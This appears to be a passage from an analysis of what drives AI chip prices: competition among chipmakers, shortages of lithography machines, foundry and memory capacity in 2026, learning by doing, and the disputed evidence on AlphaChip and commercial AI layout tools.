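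Thinner margins therefore accounted for a quarter of the fall. A price that falls by 24% every three months halves in about seven and a half months, while one that falls by 18% takes about ten and a half. Anyone who projected the trend from those years forward would have mistaken a temporary squeeze on Intel's profits for lasting technical progress. However, Aizcorbe attributes nearly all of the acceleration in price declines around 1995 to quality improvements rather than to the squeeze.

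An earlier draft, *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002), gives Intel's margin on processors for each year. The margin fell from 88% in 1993 to 73% in 1999, which took the price from 8.5 to 3.7 times the manufacturing cost. So after six years of stronger competition, Intel still earned about as much on each dollar of processor sales as Nvidia earns now. The margin fell most in 1995 and 1996, when rivals were reportedly pressing Intel hard, but it also fell in 1998 because of a recession in Asia.

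The size of the squeeze also depends on which costs are counted. Aizcorbe's figures leave out research and design costs. As Aizcorbe acknowledges, the economists Oliner and Sichel included them, looked at all of Intel's business, and found that its markup rose slightly between the first and second halves of the decade.

Intel's older chips typically started at $600 to $1,000 and sold for under $100 by the end of their lives. Nvidia, by contrast, lowered the price of an H100 only slightly between 2023 and 2025, even though buyers could by then get much better value from a GB300. Intel had also stopped cutting the posted prices of older chips by 2006, according to NBER's *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*. When a company stops cutting these prices, a price index that follows existing chips misses most of the progress, because buyers benefit only by switching to new ones.

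### Would Intel have innovated faster alone?

If Intel released better chips sooner because it feared AMD, Aizcorbe's method would count the benefit under quality rather than competition. Measuring the effect of competition on innovation requires an estimate of what Intel would have done without AMD.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, built a model to do this. In each quarter, Intel and AMD choose their prices and research budgets, and consumers decide whether to buy a new processor or keep the one they have. Spending more on research raises the chance that a company's processor moves up one step in quality, and a company that has fallen behind advances more easily because it can copy the leader. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's parameters so that its average prices, market shares and rates of innovation matched the real ones from 1993 to 2004. They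 then removed AMD and ran the model again.

In the model, processor quality improved 4.2% faster without AMD. Processors last for many years, so a monopolist still competes with the processors it has already sold and has to offer something better to sell more. It can also charge more for each improvement than it could with a rival, which makes research more profitable. Intel alone spent about twice as much on research in the model as Intel and AMD did together, although the extra spending produced little extra progress.

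Consumers were nevertheless about $12 billion a year worse off without AMD, because prices were 50% higher. Processor performance doubled about every seven quarters in this period. At that pace, 4.2% faster innovation would take about 24 years to make up for a 50% higher price.

The price effect is also a check on the Cournot model. A 50% price difference is about 0.6 of a doubling, less than half of the 1.3 doublings that the simple formula gives for a second seller. The effect may have been smaller because AMD was a weaker company than Intel and because Intel's old processors already limited what it could charge.

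The effect of competition on innovation depends on the model's assumptions. Competition sped up innovation when Goettler and Gordon assumed that companies ignore how today's prices affect future demand. It also did so when consumers cared a lot about quality and little about price, although the estimated preferences for processors were far from that case. With a second Intel in place of AMD, price competition became so intense that innovation was 20% slower than under a monopoly.

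### The inverted U

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition increases innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with market power innovate more, and Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues proposed that both can be right, depending on how much competition there already is.

In their theory, two companies in an industry are either level or one step apart. Level companies share the market, and the more fiercely they compete, the less each earns. Getting ahead is then worth more, so competition makes them innovate faster. A company that has fallen behind has the opposite incentive. It can only hope to draw level, and fierce competition makes being level less profitable, so it tries less hard. The simplest version of the model gives the two rates of innovation as

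level company: e = √(h² + 2kπ) − h

company behind: b = √(h² + e² + 2π) − h − e

Here π is the leader's profit, h is how quickly a company that is behind catches up by copying alone, and k measures competition. k is 0.5 when level companies collude fully and 1 when they compete away all their profit. For example, with π = 0.5 and h = 0.3, going from full collusion to full competition raises e from 0.47 to 0.74 and lowers b from 0.38 to 0.24.

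Competition also changes how often companies are level with each other. When competition is weak, companies have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries are level and more competition increases innovation. When competition is strong, one company is usually ahead, and more competition discourages the company behind from innovating. Overall innovation therefore first rises and then falls as competition increases, in an inverted U. In the numerical example, the curve is very flat, with a peak only about 2% above either end.

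Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition as one minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital. Innovation peaked when competition was about 0.95, meaning a 5% margin. Their fitted curve implies that an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer patents than one at the peak. Innovation can itself reduce competition, so they also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisation and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

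This curve isn't good evidence that more competition for Nvidia would speed up innovation, because AI chips are too far outside the range of the British data. Nvidia's operating margin of 67% is far above 5%, which seems to suggest that more competition would help. But the curve also predicts essentially no patents for an industry with a 67% margin, which is clearly wrong for a company that produces a much better chip every couple of years.

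The finding also varies between countries. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, ran the same test on American manufacturers, using exchange rates to isolate changes in competition, and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. Hashmi suggests this is because British companies were closer to their rivals technologically than American ones were, and finds some support for that in the data. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalysed the British data and again found an inverted U, but doubted that much can be learned about innovation from trends in patents.

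Goettler and Gordon avoid that last problem because they measure how fast processors run. They also show that part of the inverted-U theory depends on products wearing out quickly. When products last, as chips do, companies that are behind can respond to fiercer competition by innovating more.

### Which case fits AI chips

Competition is more likely to help innovation in AI chips than it was in personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004, mainly because the AI chip market is growing faster. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel had to improve its processors to sell more of them. Spending on AI chips grew by about 56% in the year to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and most of the chips bought added to capacity instead of replacing old ones. A monopolist in such a market can sell plenty of chips without improving them much. Goettler and Gordon say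 their result could reverse if the market grew faster. They could not simulate a continuously growing market, but when they raised the share of first-time buyers, the monopolist innovated less and the competing companies innovated more.

AI developers probably also care more about quality than computer buyers did, because a faster chip saves them servers, buildings and power. The rough comparison of production costs suggests that Google and Nvidia are nearly level, which is when competition should encourage innovation most. Nvidia licensed Groq's designs as competition in inference grew, a small example of a company trying to get back ahead.

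Even a much thinner margin would cover Nvidia's spending on research. What a rival might reduce is the reward for spending that money.

Goettler and Gordon's simulations give some idea of how much the rate could change. The last column of the table below applies their results to AI chips, assuming Nvidia is currently close enough to a monopoly for those results to apply.

| Sellers | Innovation compared with a monopoly | Doubling time (years) |
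|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1.7 |
| A leader and a weaker rival, like Intel and AMD | −4% | 1.8 |
| Two equal rivals that copy each other easily | −20% | 2.1 |
| Two equal rivals that copy each other less easily | +11% | 1.5 |

The third row assumes that copying is as easy as it was for Intel and AMD, which licensed each other's technology widely. The last row assumes it is only 40% as easy. If copying is harder still, the company that is behind eventually gives up, and innovation slows again.

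Even in the worst of these cases, buyers would be better off for years. If a second seller lowered the price by 1.3 doublings and innovation then became 20% slower, the slower progress would take about 11 years to cancel the price cut. The more worrying outcome is that rivals reduce the reward for designing better chips while scarce manufacturing capacity keeps the price from falling.

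## More manufacturers of chips, memory and packaging

A new chip designer gives buyers another chip to choose from but doesn't increase the number of chips the world can make. Epoch AI names advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three main limits on AI chip production. All three have been in short supply since 2023. TSMC makes most of the advanced wafers and controls nearly all CoWoS capacity, and only three companies make HBM.

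When a new chip designer gets wafers from TSMC, other designers get fewer, so buyers gain only if the newcomer gets more operations out of each wafer than the others would have.

New manufacturers could add capacity. But they too depend on scarce supplies, starting with the machines that print the circuits.

### Lithography machines

The most advanced factories print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project a pattern onto the wafer using very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

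ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) said it would expand capacity by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would raise output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Euronext (2026) reported that customers had already booked nearly all of the capacity through 2027. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed this larger output in both years.

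The price of the machines has little effect on the price of chips. A machine that prints 230 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time and lasts only five years would make about 8 million exposures, at a cost of €30 each. If a wafer needs 20 exposures, the machine adds about €600 to the cost of the wafer, or 4% of the $17,000 that TSMC charges for it. ASML plans to charge more from 2027, but even a 25% increase would raise the cost of a wafer by only about 1%.

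The number of machines matters much more. Logic and memory factories both need them, and a new manufacturer that buys ten of the 85 machines made in 2027 leaves 75 for everyone else. New factories therefore have the same problem as new designers until ASML can make more machines. Existing machines can be made somewhat more productive, and a model due in early 2027 will print 13% more wafers an hour than the current one.

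### Leading-edge logic

The AI boom has made contract chip manufacturing more concentrated. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, while Samsung's fell from 9.4% to 7.2%, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts their shares at 72.5% and 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures include older kinds of chips, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced ones.

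TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre lines were full in the second quarter, and Samsung raised its prices for comparable processes, according to UDN's *研調：台積電第2季晶圓代工市占72.5%創新高穩居龍頭 擴大和三星差距* (2026). A smaller supplier has little reason to charge less to win customers when the largest one has no spare capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for ASML's equipment. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits and the time to reach full production. At the current rate of progress, FLOP per dollar would double more than twice before a new factory planned today was fully running.

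Money is another barrier. Intel, for example, is spending tens of billions of dollars on its foundry expansion. A newcomer also has to reach an acceptable yield and persuade designers to adapt their chips to its process. Designers may not want to do that until they have seen the yield.

### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

Competition has increased more in HBM than in logic. Park (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, gives these shares of HBM revenue, from the research firm Counterpoint:

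| Supplier | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |

Samsung's share had been only 15% in the second quarter of 2025. It gained share with HBM4, the newest type, by using a more advanced memory process than its rivals.

A memory maker can't sell HBM to Nvidia until its product passes Nvidia's tests. SK hynix was ready to mass-produce HBM4 in September 2025 and then supplied Nvidia with many samples, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026). Samsung passed the final tests in January 2026, but SK hynix still reportedly got about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4 orders for the year, partly because of its record of high yields. A company that has never made HBM would have to build a factory, learn to stack the chips reliably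 and then pass the same tests.

Packaging should be easier to enter, because its wiring is much coarser than the circuits on a logic die and doesn't require EUV machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has added the packaging company SPIL as a partner and has an agreement with another, Amkor.

But a packaging company with a low yield wastes expensive parts. At the B200 costs given earlier, a packaging yield of 65% instead of 80% would add about $1,100 to the cost of each working chip. This is as much as Nvidia pays for the packaging itself, so Nvidia would only break even if a newcomer with that yield packaged its chips for free. Rising memory prices add to TSMC's advantage because they make each failed package more expensive.

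### The memory shortage of 2026

The price of DRAM, the type of memory used in ordinary computers and in HBM, rose steeply from late 2025. The table gives TrendForce's figures.

| Quarter | Rise in DRAM contract prices |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% (forecast) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) |

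*The first, second and last rows exclude HBM. Each rise is relative to the previous quarter.*

The first two figures are from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), the next two are from ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), and the last is from UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Multiplied together, they imply an eightfold increase in 15 months.

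Most buyers probably paid less than this. DRAM revenue grew 4.7-fold, from $41 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $193 billion a year later, while the contract prices in the table rose about sevenfold. Even if shipments hardly grew, the average price rose at most 4.7-fold. HBM prices rose much less than ordinary DRAM prices, and long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases.

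The memory shortage began when cloud companies started buying more ordinary servers as well as AI servers. Memory makers moved their best production lines to server memory and HBM, leaving less memory for phones and personal computers, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026).

Prices can rise this much without an enormous increase in demand. When supply is limited, the price has to rise until some buyers give up:

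new price / old price = (growth in demand / growth in supply)^(1 / elasticity)

Suppose demand for memory grows 1.5-fold, meaning that buyers would want 1.5 times as much at the old price. Suppose also that the elasticity is 0.3, so that a 1% price rise reduces purchases by only 0.3%. If supply stays the same, the price rises 3.9-fold. If manufacturers produce 30% more, it rises only 1.6-fold. An elasticity this low is plausible in the short run because a server is useless without memory, and a cloud company won't leave a $32,000 chip idle to save money on memory.

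Colette Kress of Nvidia similarly attributed the shortage to the same surge in demand that drives Nvidia's growth, and described "extreme pricing conditions" (NDTV Profit, 2026). Nvidia has been absorbing the higher costs on orders it had already accepted. It has also signed multiyear memory contracts, which account for most of the $111 billion increase in its purchase commitments between July and October, and may pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. The contracts should encourage memory makers to build factories, but they leave less memory for new chip designers.

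HBM was probably not the main cause of Nvidia's higher costs in the first half of 2026. The average price of HBM fell in the year to the second quarter, while ordinary DRAM prices surged, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). TrendForce had predicted a fall in HBM prices because all three suppliers were competing to sell the older HBM3E. Nvidia also buys ordinary types of memory for the processors in its systems.

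HBM is unlikely to stay cheap, because it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same production capacity. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the standard server memory. Once DDR5 becomes more profitable than HBM, memory makers will switch capacity to it unless HBM buyers pay more. Like TrendForce, Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, according to NOWnews' *全球最新DRAM市佔率三星拉開差距！研調點名南亞科表現突出* (2026).

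If HBM prices rose by half, a B200 would cost about $1,840 more to make. If Nvidia added only that amount to the selling price, the price would rise by 6%. If it kept the same percentage margin, the price would rise by 29%, which would cancel more than a third of a doubling in chip performance per dollar, or seven to eight months of progress at the current rate. Kress's forecast that Nvidia's margin will recover slightly suggests that buyers will pay more than the extra cost of the memory.

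The shortage is also affecting chip design. Nvidia is reportedly considering HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve, which could let the same supply of memory support 50% more chips. But ITHome reports that each gigabyte would cost 10% to 20% more in 2027, because the cost of each stack's base die would be spread over fewer layers.

ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026. If upgrading a factory takes about two years, much of the additional memory will arrive in 2028.

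### Intel, Samsung and new factories

Intel is the most important potential rival to TSMC because it already has advanced factories. Alphabet has reportedly ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028, which would be one of the strongest endorsements yet of Intel's foundry business. That is about two-thirds of the number of Blackwell chips Epoch AI assumed when estimating Nvidia's packaging costs, though the AI chip market will probably be much larger by 2028. The Tech Portal's *Google selects Intel to manufacture more than 3 million in-house AI chips* (2026) says chip designers worry about relying too heavily on TSMC. Nvidia is also studying whether Intel could help it combine several graphics processors in one package, but has not placed an order.

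Intel could be useful even if its yield were much lower than TSMC's. If it charged the same per wafer but only half as many dies worked, the logic dies in a B200 would cost about $1,100 more, including losses in packaging. That increase is just over 3% of the selling price, and a buyer who can't get enough chips would gladly pay it. The bigger drawback is that each wafer would produce half as many working chips.

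Samsung also has advanced factories, and it is the only company that makes both HBM and leading-edge logic for other companies. It makes the base dies for its own HBM4. At the end of 2025, its foundry business shipped new 2-nanometre products and returned to profit, despite using slightly less of its capacity. Filling spare capacity at Samsung or Intel adds chips sooner than building a new factory, because the machines are already installed.

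Rapidus, a Japanese company with government funding, aims to begin mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in 2027. It has no experience of large-scale production, so it will probably add little to the supply of AI chips for several years after that.

Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Austin, Texas, would make chips for Tesla and SpaceX. According to Republic World's *Google's Rumoured TPU Order Gives Intel Foundry Ambitions a Major Boost*, Musk intends to use Intel's 14A process, so Terafab would not have to develop its own. ASML has included the project in its expansion plans. Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, but a chip factory can't open until its lithography machines arrive. With a normal lead time, Terafab would not reach full production until around 2030 or 2031.

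### Chinese manufacturers

Export controls bar Chinese manufacturers from buying EUV machines. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has to print its finest circuits with older equipment and repeated exposures, which raises costs and tends to lower yields. This also limits Huawei, which designs AI chips but relies mainly on SMIC to make them.

SMIC's revenue grew 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but UDN attributes the growth to customers such as computer makers and to chips that support AI processors, not to the AI processors themselves. China's three largest foundries together had 8.5% of the market, down from a peak of about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They have expanded production of older chips, while demand has grown mostly for advanced ones.

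Chinese AI chip designers also need HBM. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that buyers other than the four largest American designers took about 38% of the world's supply in the last quarter of 2024. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before export controls took effect.

CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is more likely to affect prices in the rest of the world. Its share of DRAM revenue nearly doubled in a year to 7%, and a planned second factory in Beijing would raise its output to about 600,000 wafers a month, compared with Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. Each CXMT wafer probably holds less memory because the company can't use EUV machines, but Apple has reportedly lobbied the US government for permission to buy its chips.

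CXMT could make AI chips cheaper without selling any HBM. If it supplied more of the memory in phones and personal computers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could use more of their capacity for HBM. The effect would be largest if companies outside China were free to buy from CXMT, but even sales within China would replace some memory that the other three now sell.

### Learning by doing

Chip manufacturers become more efficient with practice, so having too many of them could be a problem because each would get less practice. When a memory chip first goes into production, up to 90% of the chips may be faulty. As engineers find and fix the causes, this share can fall below 10%.

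Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this effect with quarterly data on 32 DRAM makers from 1974 to 1992. They had no figures for production costs, so they inferred each company's costs from the market price and its market share, using the Cournot model. Costs fell by an average of 20% each time cumulative output doubled:

cost = first cost × experience^(−0.32)

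A company that has made ten times as many chips therefore has costs 52% lower. But companies also learn from each other. Irwin and Klenow found that a chip made by a rival teaches a company about 0.3 times as much as one it makes itself:

experience = own output + 0.3 × rivals' output

This knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them. It could have spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or informal conversations, but the data don't show which.

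If several companies share the same total output equally, each has less experience than a single producer would, and so its costs are higher.

| Equal producers | Relative cost if companies learn only from themselves | Relative cost if they also learn from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

For example, if two producers are equal, each has made half the total and learns from the other half at 0.3 of the normal rate. Each therefore has 0.5 + 0.15, or 0.65, of the experience a single producer would have, and its costs are 0.65^(−0.32), or 1.15, times as high. Each further producer raises costs by less, because companies learn more from rivals as their own share shrinks.

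These figures are uncertain. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with production, the average learning rate was still 18%, but it ranged from 1% to 32% across generations of chips. If costs fall mainly with time, splitting production among manufacturers does less harm. Modern logic chips are also much more complicated than the memory chips of the 1980s, and manufacturers may guard their knowledge more closely.

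*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that costs fall because of deliberate work to improve yields, not just from producing more, so a newcomer that invests heavily in this work can learn faster than its output suggests. It also found that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a process to another factory, which may be a problem for Terafab if it uses Intel's process.

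Little of the experience gained from making one generation of chips carries over to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that earlier experience gave a meaningful benefit in only two of seven generations. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven companies entered the market and five left. A new generation therefore gives newcomers and weaker rivals a chance to catch up, as Samsung did when HBM4 arrived.

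Lower profit margins would probably outweigh the learning lost by splitting production. If TSMC had to share the market with an equal rival and its gross margin fell from 66% to 50%, wafers would be 23% cheaper, even though they would cost 15% more to produce. A B200 would then cost only about 4% less to make, because its logic dies are a small part of the total cost.

Another HBM maker could make a larger difference. Going from three equal suppliers to four would raise their costs by about 4%. If the extra competition also cut their margins from 80% to 60%, HBM would cost about half as much, and a B200 would cost over a quarter less. This assumes HBM currently earns about the same margin as SK hynix's business as a whole. Much of the saving would come from ending the shortage, which the three existing suppliers could also do by building more factories.

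## AI that improves circuits and layouts

Chip designers mostly use machine learning to search through possible designs. Engineers decide what a circuit must do, and a program tries thousands of ways to build it. A better design might take up less silicon, use less power or run faster, and each affects the price of compute differently.

### From architecture to tape-out

Architects first decide what the chip will contain, including how many matrix units and how much on-chip memory. Engineers then describe the logic in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what the circuit does in each clock cycle. Synthesis software turns this code into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, which are small, ready-made logic gates. The larger ones, called macros, are mostly blocks of memory.

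The next stage, physical design, gives every component a position. Engineers usually place the macros first, and software fits the standard cells around them. The software then adds the power supply and clock signal and routes the remaining wires through layers of metal above the silicon. If a signal arrives too late or the wires don't fit, the engineers change the layout or even the RTL. Once the design passes all its checks, they send it to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

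A chip has dozens of blocks, each with up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that engineers spent months placing a block's macros by hand, partly because the software could take 72 hours to evaluate each attempt.

Engineers judge a circuit design by its power, performance and area (PPA). Improving one can worsen the others. For example, larger gates can make a circuit faster but take up more space and use more power. A claim that AI improved a circuit's PPA by 20% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three improved and what happened to the other two.

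### How AlphaChip places macros

Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google built the best-known AI system for chip layout, later named AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times and gradually favours the choices that led to high scores. AlphaChip treats the layout of a block as a game in which each move places one macro.

Before each move, a neural network receives the state: the netlist, the size and type of each component, the positions chosen so far and the next macro to place. Its action is to choose a cell for that macro on a grid that covers the block, typically about 30 rows by 30 columns. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too crowded. It places the largest macros first, while there is still room for them.

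A chip has far too many possible layouts to try them all. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to arrange a thousand items on a thousand grid cells, compared with the usual estimate of about 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go.

Every block has a different netlist, so the network has to work with any pattern of connections. It represents each component i by a list of numbers vᵢ and each connection by another list eᵢⱼ, and updates them in turn:

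eᵢⱼ = f(vᵢ, vⱼ, wᵢⱼ)

vᵢ = average of eᵢⱼ over all components j connected to i

Here f is a small neural network and wᵢⱼ is a learned weight for the connection. After several rounds, each component's numbers also carry information about components several connections away. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this part of the network to predict the scores of 10,000 finished layouts. They then added one output that gives a probability for each grid cell and another that predicts the final score.

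Once all the macros are in place, a quick simulation positions the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected clusters together, and pushes overlapping clusters apart. Only then does the program receive a reward:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The length of each connection is estimated as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its endpoints:

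length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For endpoints at (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 6), this gives 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion is the average demand for wiring in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how crowded the components are. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01 in the original work.

AlphaChip's reward leaves out power and timing, which are what engineers care about. A full evaluation of a layout takes hours, but training needs tens of thousands of layouts, so each score has to take milliseconds. AlphaChip therefore optimises a rough proxy, and its success depends on how well that proxy predicts the quality of the finished chip.

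AlphaChip can also learn from earlier blocks. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPU, then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a pre-trained network did about as well after six hours as one trained from scratch did after 48.

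### Google's results

The 2021 paper compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with the layouts that Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU.

| Block | Area | Power | Wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% | −4.0% | +0.3% |
| 2 | −16.3% | −12.1% | −6.1% |
| 3 | −0.2% | −2.8% | +0.3% |
| 4 | −0.5% | +1.8% | −2.3% |
| 5 | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% |
| All five | −2.6% | −3.8% | −2.8% |

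*AlphaChip's layouts compared with the engineers' layouts.*

Most of the improvement comes from the second block. In the other four blocks, area fell by only 0.3% and power by 0.9%. The larger claim was that AlphaChip took under six hours, while the engineers took months.

Goldie and colleagues report that Google later used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and seven in its Axion processor. They also describe a blind test from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

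Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's TPU layouts superhuman. Google used them in three TPU generations, which is good evidence that they worked well, because a bad layout could harm a multibillion-dollar project. But Google has not published how much power or area the layouts saved compared with the best alternative. It has also given few details of AlphaChip's progress since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

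### The dispute over AlphaChip

Outside researchers couldn't repeat the original experiments because Google kept the TPU blocks private. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, San Diego, published a first test on other designs in 2023. They found that AlphaChip did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps most of the ones that help. Early on it also accepts some harmful changes to avoid getting stuck.

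Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, used this test and an unpublished one by other Google researchers to argue that AlphaChip had not improved on existing methods. Markov objected that five blocks were too few, that the proxy ignored timing, and that the six-hour figure excluded pre-training. The last objection matters little to the comparison with months of human work, because 48 hours of pre-training spread over five blocks adds less than ten hours to each.

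Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team hadn't tested their method properly because it had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to generate practice layouts, stopped training too early and run its tests on older manufacturing technology. They also pointed out that Markov hadn't disclosed in the article that he had co-written the unpublished study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Markov repeated allegations of research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated, removed a warning it had added and published an addendum instead of a retraction.

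*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025, is a later and better test. Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024. They generated practice layouts with about ten times as many processes as before, doubled the recommended amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They then ran each layout through commercial software to measure the final result.

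| Design, 7-nanometre process | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| BlackParrot | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| MemPool Group | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

*Total length of wire after routing, relative to AlphaChip. Lower is better.*

The commercial tool produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine combinations of design and manufacturing process. The differences in power were smaller. For example, the commercial tool's layout for MemPool Group in the table used 4% less power than AlphaChip's. AlphaChip did have better timing than simulated annealing in six of the nine cases.

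The test also supports the criticism of the proxy. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by proxy score and compared that ranking with the final measurements. In about 70% of pairs, the layout with the better proxy score had shorter wires, and in about 66% it used less power. For timing, the proxy was barely better than chance. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other qualities that matter in a layout, including power delivery and electrical characteristics, and argues for learning the reward from expert layouts.

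Timing results are also noisy. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design, total timing violations varied about sixfold, while power varied by less than 1%. The timing gains in the 2021 paper could therefore be partly luck, but the 12% power saving on the second block probably wasn't.

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training can matter. On a version of Ariane four times the usual size, AlphaChip failed when trained from scratch but succeeded when training started from Google's pre-trained network. But on the ordinary version, pre-training didn't make AlphaChip noticeably faster.

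AlphaChip also used far more computing, the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours for one version of BlackParrot, compared with 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial tool. The AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 at the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues give. That is a lot for an academic laboratory but very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier chip, so it is a poor reason for Google to reject a better layout.

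Google could still dispute the new test because it includes no TPU blocks and omits a newer method of placing standard cells that Google now recommends. Kahng also helped develop one of the methods that the 2021 paper claimed to beat. But the original objections about pre-training, computing power and old manufacturing processes no longer explain AlphaChip's poor results. It is now fairly clear that the public version does not beat good existing software on public designs. We still don't know how much Google's internal version helps on TPUs.

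Even the gains in the 2021 paper would lower the price of compute only slightly. Electricity is about 7% of a data centre's annual cost, so using 3.8% less would cut that cost by under 0.3%. The saving would be worth more where a power shortage limits the number of chips, because the same site could run about 4% more of them.

### Commercial optimisers

Most chip companies don't write their own layout software. They license electronic design automation (EDA) tools from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, which now include machine learning. These tools have hundreds of settings, and engineers used to choose them by experience and trial and error. Synopsys's DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning to search for better ones. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, give its reward as a weighted sum:

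reward = w₁ × timing + w₂ × power + w₃ × area

Unlike AlphaChip's reward, this reward directly includes timing and power. Cadence's tool, Cerebrus, also reuses what it learned on earlier designs, and can do so when moving from a 7-nanometre chip to a 5-nanometre one, for example.

By 2024, customers had completed hundreds of designs with these tools, but the published gains come from the vendors and their customers. Synopsys announced in 2023 that DSO.ai had helped SK hynix reduce the area of a chip's standard cells by 15% and of the whole die by 5%. Cadence advertised gains of up to 20% in power, performance and area when it launched Cerebrus in 2021. Vendors choose which results to publicise, and "up to 20%" is the best case. It is also difficult to tell how much of the gain came from AI without knowing how hard engineers had worked on the earlier version.

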